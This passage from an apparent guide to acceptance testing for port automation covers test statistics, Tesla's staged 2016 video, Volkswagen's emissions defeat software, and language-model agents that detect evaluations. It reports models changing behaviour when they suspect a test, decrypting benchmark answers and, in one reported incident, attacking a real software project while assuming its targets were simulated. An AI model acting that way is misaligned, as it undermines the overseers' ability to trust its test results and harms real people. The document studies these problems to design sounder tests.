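where *θ* is the starting confidence (0.8), *ε* the low rate (0.001) and *b* the limit (0.05). The port reaches 95% confidence after 31 clean runs. If it started with 90% confidence it would need 15, with 50% it would need 59, and with 20% it would need 87.

The starting confidence is the weak point, because if the 80% is only the vendor's opinion, the 31 runs are much weaker evidence than they appear. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the same version of the software. A retrained model would need its own bench results.

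Evidence from another port deserves some weight, but less than the port's own. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving such evidence a reduced weight, and criticises the common practice of either accepting it in full or discarding it. If the port counted ten clean runs at another terminal as one of its own, 400 clean runs there would replace 40 of its 59 runs. Choosing the weight takes judgement, because runs at a dry terminal in Spain may be a poor guide to how the system will perform in North Sea fog.

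A single failure can also destroy earlier confidence. Salako and Muhammad studied monitors that can make two kinds of error, missing a danger or raising a false alarm. In one of their analyses, the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes one of these errors. In that case, no number of correct decisions after a single failure brings confidence back to 95%. If there is evidence that both kinds of error are always possible, confidence can recover, but this can take about a thousand times as many correct decisions as an analysis that ignores the kind of error would require. The port should therefore ask which failures were misses and which were false alarms before it relies on a vendor's failure count.

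## How a product can pass without being robust

Suppose the truck completes all 59 runs with a covered lens. The 5% limit on its failure rate applies to the delivered fleet only if those trucks behave in daily work as this one did in the test. They may not if the vendor set up the demonstration to succeed or tuned the product to the announced faults. A software agent may also behave differently when something about the task looks like a test, even if nobody intended it to.

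### Arranged demonstrations

A vendor that controls a demonstration can choose the weather, the route and the truck, and then show only the best run. If a truck finishes a route without help in one of five attempts on average, a vendor that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean run. A buyer who sees only that run can't tell the truck from a reliable one.

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X that appeared to drive itself. The video shows nearly four minutes of driving on side streets, on a highway and in a car park, and the man in the driver's seat never takes the wheel (Fortune, 2023). The opening text stated that he was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the car needed "no human input at all".

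Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, gave a different account in July 2022 when he testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Claims Journal (2023) reports that the video showed the car stopping at a red light and accelerating at a green one, which the system on sale could not do. According to Boing Boing (2023), the car followed a predetermined route, and human drivers took over at times. Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand. A test car hit a fence during attempts to film the car parking itself.

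Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", as quoted in Xural's *Tesla’s 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company’s engineer testifies*. That is a reasonable purpose for a film about a prototype, but The Drive notes that the opening text described the system in the present tense, so viewers had no reason to think the video showed a plan.

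The port can treat a vendor's film as advertising and ask for records of how many attempts the vendor made, when a person intervened, and whether the vendor had mapped the route specially. For its own test, the port can choose the route that morning and pick the truck by serial number from the vendor's finished stock. It should also log every command that reaches the truck from outside, because a remote operator could help without anyone in the yard noticing. If a small vendor has only one finished truck, the port has to rely on checks after delivery.

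### Products fitted to the announced faults

An engineer who knows that the port will cover a lens with black cloth can add a check for black images. This is honest work, but the check may not detect a lens covered in mud.

Machine learning makes such narrow improvements likely, because a model can become very good at handling the exact fault in its training examples. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2018 with image-recognition networks. A network trained on pictures with one kind of noise recognised such pictures better than people did. But a network trained on pictures with scattered black and white dots did no better than guessing on pictures with a more even grain, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

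Training on one fault sometimes helps with others. Rusak and colleagues found in 2020 that training a network with carefully tuned additive noise also improved its recognition under many kinds of damage it had not seen. Suh and colleagues' training with black camera images also helped somewhat with frozen ones, but the benefit of the defence in *RobustVLA* carried over poorly to other faults. Nobody can predict from the training alone how far the benefit will extend. The general reason, according to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems, is that testers don't know how software will perform in untested scenarios if they can't inspect its workings.

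The port can measure the benefit if the vendor still has the software from before it began preparing for the test. In this invented example, the mud hides the same part of the lens as the cloth:

| Runs passed, out of 60 | Black cloth (announced) | Mud (not announced) |
|---|---|---|
| Older software | 40 | 39 |
| Software offered for sale | 58 | 41 |

The vendor's preparation added 18 successful runs with the cloth but only two with mud, so the vendor has mostly fixed the announced fault. Without testing the older software, the port would see only 58 successful runs with the cloth and 41 with mud, and the vendor could answer that mud is harder. Testing two versions doubles the number of runs, so the port might compare them in the vendor's simulator and confirm only a few runs in the yard.

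### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. According to Work Truck, which cites a criminal complaint, they began designing a diesel engine in 2006 for "clean" cars to sell in the United States. When they realised that it could not meet the stricter emissions limits due in 2007, they began designing the software instead of an engine that complied.

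US laboratories measure a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published schedule that fixes the speed for every second. Several signals therefore distinguished the test from a journey:

- **Steering.** On the rollers, the wheels turn for minutes while the steering wheel hardly moves, as The Autopian explains.
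- **Speed and distance.** Contag and colleagues, who took the engine software apart in 2017, found that it compared the distance driven so far with the distances expected under official test schedules.
- **Running time and air pressure.** The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed both in its notice of violation.

When these signals matched a test, the car ran its full emission controls. On the road it reduced them and emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In 2014, Volkswagen offered owners a software update as a fix for faults that had led to warranty claims. The US indictment alleged that the update made the software read the steering-wheel angle to detect tests more accurately, as The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) reports.

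The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to know how clean American diesel cars were in ordinary driving and wasn't looking for fraud. In 2013, engineers it commissioned at West Virginia University put portable gas analysers in three cars and drove them through Californian cities, taking one as far as Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

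The two Volkswagens met the emissions limit when California's air regulator tested them on its rollers. The contrast with their road results was suspicious, but it did not prove cheating, because hills, cold and hard acceleration can all raise emissions. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and it recalled cars in December 2014. The regulator tested repaired cars and found that their emissions on the road were still too high. Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat on the tests in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

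The case covered about 590,000 cars in the United States, by the EPA's count, and about 11 million worldwide. In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies as part of a $4.3 billion deal that also imposed new audits and an independent monitor (Fortune, 2017). According to the Justice Department, Volkswagen also received three years' probation, and IAV, an engineering company that helped design and test the software, agreed to pay $35 million. Buybacks, repairs, compensation and legal costs were much larger than the fines. By early 2020 Volkswagen put its total cost at €31.3 billion.

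A yard truck could also detect signs of a test, since it always tracks its own position and a foam trailer doesn't look quite like a steel one. The port can use the comparison that exposed Volkswagen by measuring the same behaviour in tests and in ordinary work. If the truck starts braking 30 metres from the foam trailer but 18 metres from real trailers in its daily logs, the vendor has to explain the difference. Wet ground or a heavier load could also cause a difference, so the port should compare runs with similar loads and weather.

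### AI models that suspect a test

Small details may be enough for an agent built on a language model to treat a task as a test, even if nobody programmed it to recognize tests. This is possible because the model has learned from text that includes many descriptions of tests, and it processes its whole context before each action.

Injected faults often contain details that can reveal the test to the agent. Suppose a tester changes the stock of brake discs from 12 to 120. The new figure may be ten times any earlier one, the record may show no delivery to account for it, and the supplier may be called "Test Supplier 1". The agent may also meet a fault in every task, whereas in real use false figures appear in perhaps one reply in a thousand. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns that inconsistent tool replies and data can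 reveal a test to the model.

The tester should keep the contradictions that a real error would leave behind. If a clerk at the port mistypes a stock figure, for example, the delivery notes will contradict it, and a careful agent should notice. The tester should remove the contradictions that exist only because of the test, such as the one involving the supplier's name.

Current models very often consider whether they are being tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of the model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

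Anthropic measured something narrower, using tools that read a model's internal state. A second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the audited model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this was linked to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are from Anthropic's November 2026 safety report, as summarised in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The 96% and the 43% can't be compared directly, because the two teams used different tasks and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it.

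Other models behave similarly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that one scenario was probably fictional. Recognising a test can also make a skill score unreliable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised a public web-search test and decrypted the test's answers, so a correct answer was no longer evidence of good searching.

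### What suspicion reveals about behaviour

A model that suspects it is being tested may still act exactly as it would otherwise. Cheema's main criticism of Anthropic is that its report gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

Experiments that change only what a model is told can estimate how much its behaviour depends on being told it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, chosen because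 an earlier experiment had suggested it would be informative.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found an effect in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar decisions during real use. The tests involved long tasks in which the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but success rose substantially when the model was told the test's real purpose and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one.

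These results can be reconciled, because a model's behaviour seems to depend on what it thinks is being tested. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour, so it revealed that there was a test and hinted at its purpose. An agent that correctly guesses that the port is testing it with false stock figures may check every record twice, which would make it look more robust than it is. An agent that thinks the port is testing its speed may skip checks it would normally make.

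Good behaviour in a test that the agent had recognised is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, but bad behaviour still counts. AISI investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a test. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A vendor shouldn't be able to excuse an order for 4,000 pallets by saying that its agent thought the order was fictitious.

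Newer Claude models behaved better when investigators replayed the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A port can't expect to settle by reading logs a question that two teams of specialists can't settle.

The port also can't rely on comparing runs in which the agent voiced suspicion with runs in which it didn't. The clumsiest faults arouse the most suspicion and are also the easiest to detect, so the agent would appear to do better in the runs where it was suspicious even if suspicion had no effect. It would be fairer for the port to search its records for false stock figures that occurred naturally and compare how often the agent used them with how often it used injected figures of similar size.

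The port shouldn't fail an agent for reporting suspicion, because that would give vendors a reason to train their models not to report it. The port would then lose useful information without getting a more reliable agent.

### Disclosing the kinds of fault and withholding the instances

If the port kept all the faults it injects secret, vendors could no longer prepare for particular ones. But they could fairly object that they can't price such a requirement, that the port might choose faults outside the promised operating conditions, and that a dishonest official might pick faults to suit a favourite bidder.

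The port's sample contract avoids most of this for a covered lens by withholding only which camera will be covered and when, and the port can do the same for a wider range of faults. It might publish the pass mark and announce that one camera will lose part of its view to dirt, water, glare or a frozen image, for 1 to 60 seconds, anywhere on the listed routes. It would then draw the specific faults by lot and leave the list with a notary before any truck arrives. All bidders would face the same list, and after the last run they could check that the port followed it. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 similarly keeps a test dataset from developers.

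The port has to do some preparation and pay the notary's fee. It also has to draw a new list for every purchase, because a vendor that has been through one test knows the instances used in it. Some disputes will remain, such as whether dried salt counts as dirt. Luck also matters, since three draws can all turn out harsh, while 59 are likely to include a fair mixture.

If the port discloses the kinds of fault it will inject, the vendor still learns which ones it can neglect. The port could therefore add a few runs with unannounced kinds of fault and report the results without letting them decide the sale. The vendor has less reason to object to such runs, and the port learns whether the truck can also handle faults that aren't on the published list.

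Random timing makes it harder for a product, or its vendor, to anticipate the fault, but it wastes runs. If the truck relies on the covered camera during only a quarter of the route, the port needs about 236 attempts to get 59 in which the fault is active. The port can save time by injecting faults only where the camera matters, but then they follow a pattern, always starting near the trailer. Mixing in runs without any fault hides this pattern and also provides the baseline. These measures don't hide that it is a test day.

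The port can also have its own staff operate the product, as the Pentagon did when it replaced the vendors' pilots with soldiers. Training the staff takes time. The vendor's engineers could still adjust the software remotely between runs, so the port should block remote access during the test series or record every connection.

### Faults from field logs

Faults copied from field logs look more natural than invented ones because they have the uneven timing and messy details of real faults. The port could copy the pattern of dirt that blocked a camera over a wet weekend, or a false stock figure along with the delivery notes around it.

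A recorded drive doesn't respond to what the truck does during the test. If the port replays old images to the truck's computer and the truck brakes earlier than the original one did, the images still show it approaching the trailer at the old speed. The port should therefore extract only the fault, the dirt or the delay, from the recording and apply it to the live images.

This work requires logs and someone to search them and, often, remove names and prices. A new model of truck has no logs, so the port would have to use logs from another product with different cameras. Logs also contain only faults that have already happened and been noticed. If the vendor supplied the logs, it may have trained the product on them, and the port would again be testing announced faults.

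### Checking what arrives

The port can compare fingerprints to prove that a delivered truck runs the tested software. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from all the files, and changing a single character in any file produces a different one. The tester calculates it before and after the test series, and again on every truck that arrives. The calculation takes little computing, but the port's own device has to read the files, because the truck's software could be written to report the fingerprint of the approved version. The port also needs a new reference fingerprint after every update.

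A matching fingerprint shows that the product is the same one that was tested, but the product may still behave differently outside the test. A match would not have exposed Volkswagen, which sold cars with the same kind of software that regulators had tested. Fingerprints are also little help with an agent that runs on the vendor's computers, because the port can't read the files there.

Spot checks after delivery can find differences that a fingerprint misses, such as a cheaper lens or a badly fitted scanner. Suppose 6 of the 30 delivered trucks are worse than the one tested. If the port checks three trucks at random, it has a 50% chance of picking at least one of the six. With eight trucks, the chance is 87%. Each check takes a truck out of service for about half a day, and a short check may miss the defect.

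These checks are most informative when they look like ordinary work. The West Virginia engineers drove the cars on public roads. For the software agent, the port could place a false stock figure in the database on a normal day and hold all outgoing orders for an hour so that no mistaken order reaches a supplier. The contract has to allow the test, and a few staff have to know about it in case a manager acts on the false figure.

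Penalties deter cheating only if detection is likely enough. If a vendor would gain €3 million by supplying worse trucks and the port's checks have a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed €6 million. If the chance of detection is 87%, about €3.4 million is enough, so extra spot checks can replace part of the penalty. A smaller penalty helps small vendors, which might refuse a contract that could bankrupt them.

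When Volkswagen sold the cars, US law allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, or about $22 billion for 590,000 cars. The company went ahead anyway, presumably because the people involved didn't expect anyone to measure the exhaust on the road.

A penalty for deception also does not cover a product that behaves differently in tests without anyone intending it. The port would have to prove intent, and there may be none if the product is a language model that responds to signs of a test. The contract should therefore base repairs, refunds and the right to return the product on measured behaviour, and reserve the heavier penalty for a vendor that knowingly supplied something other than what the port tested.
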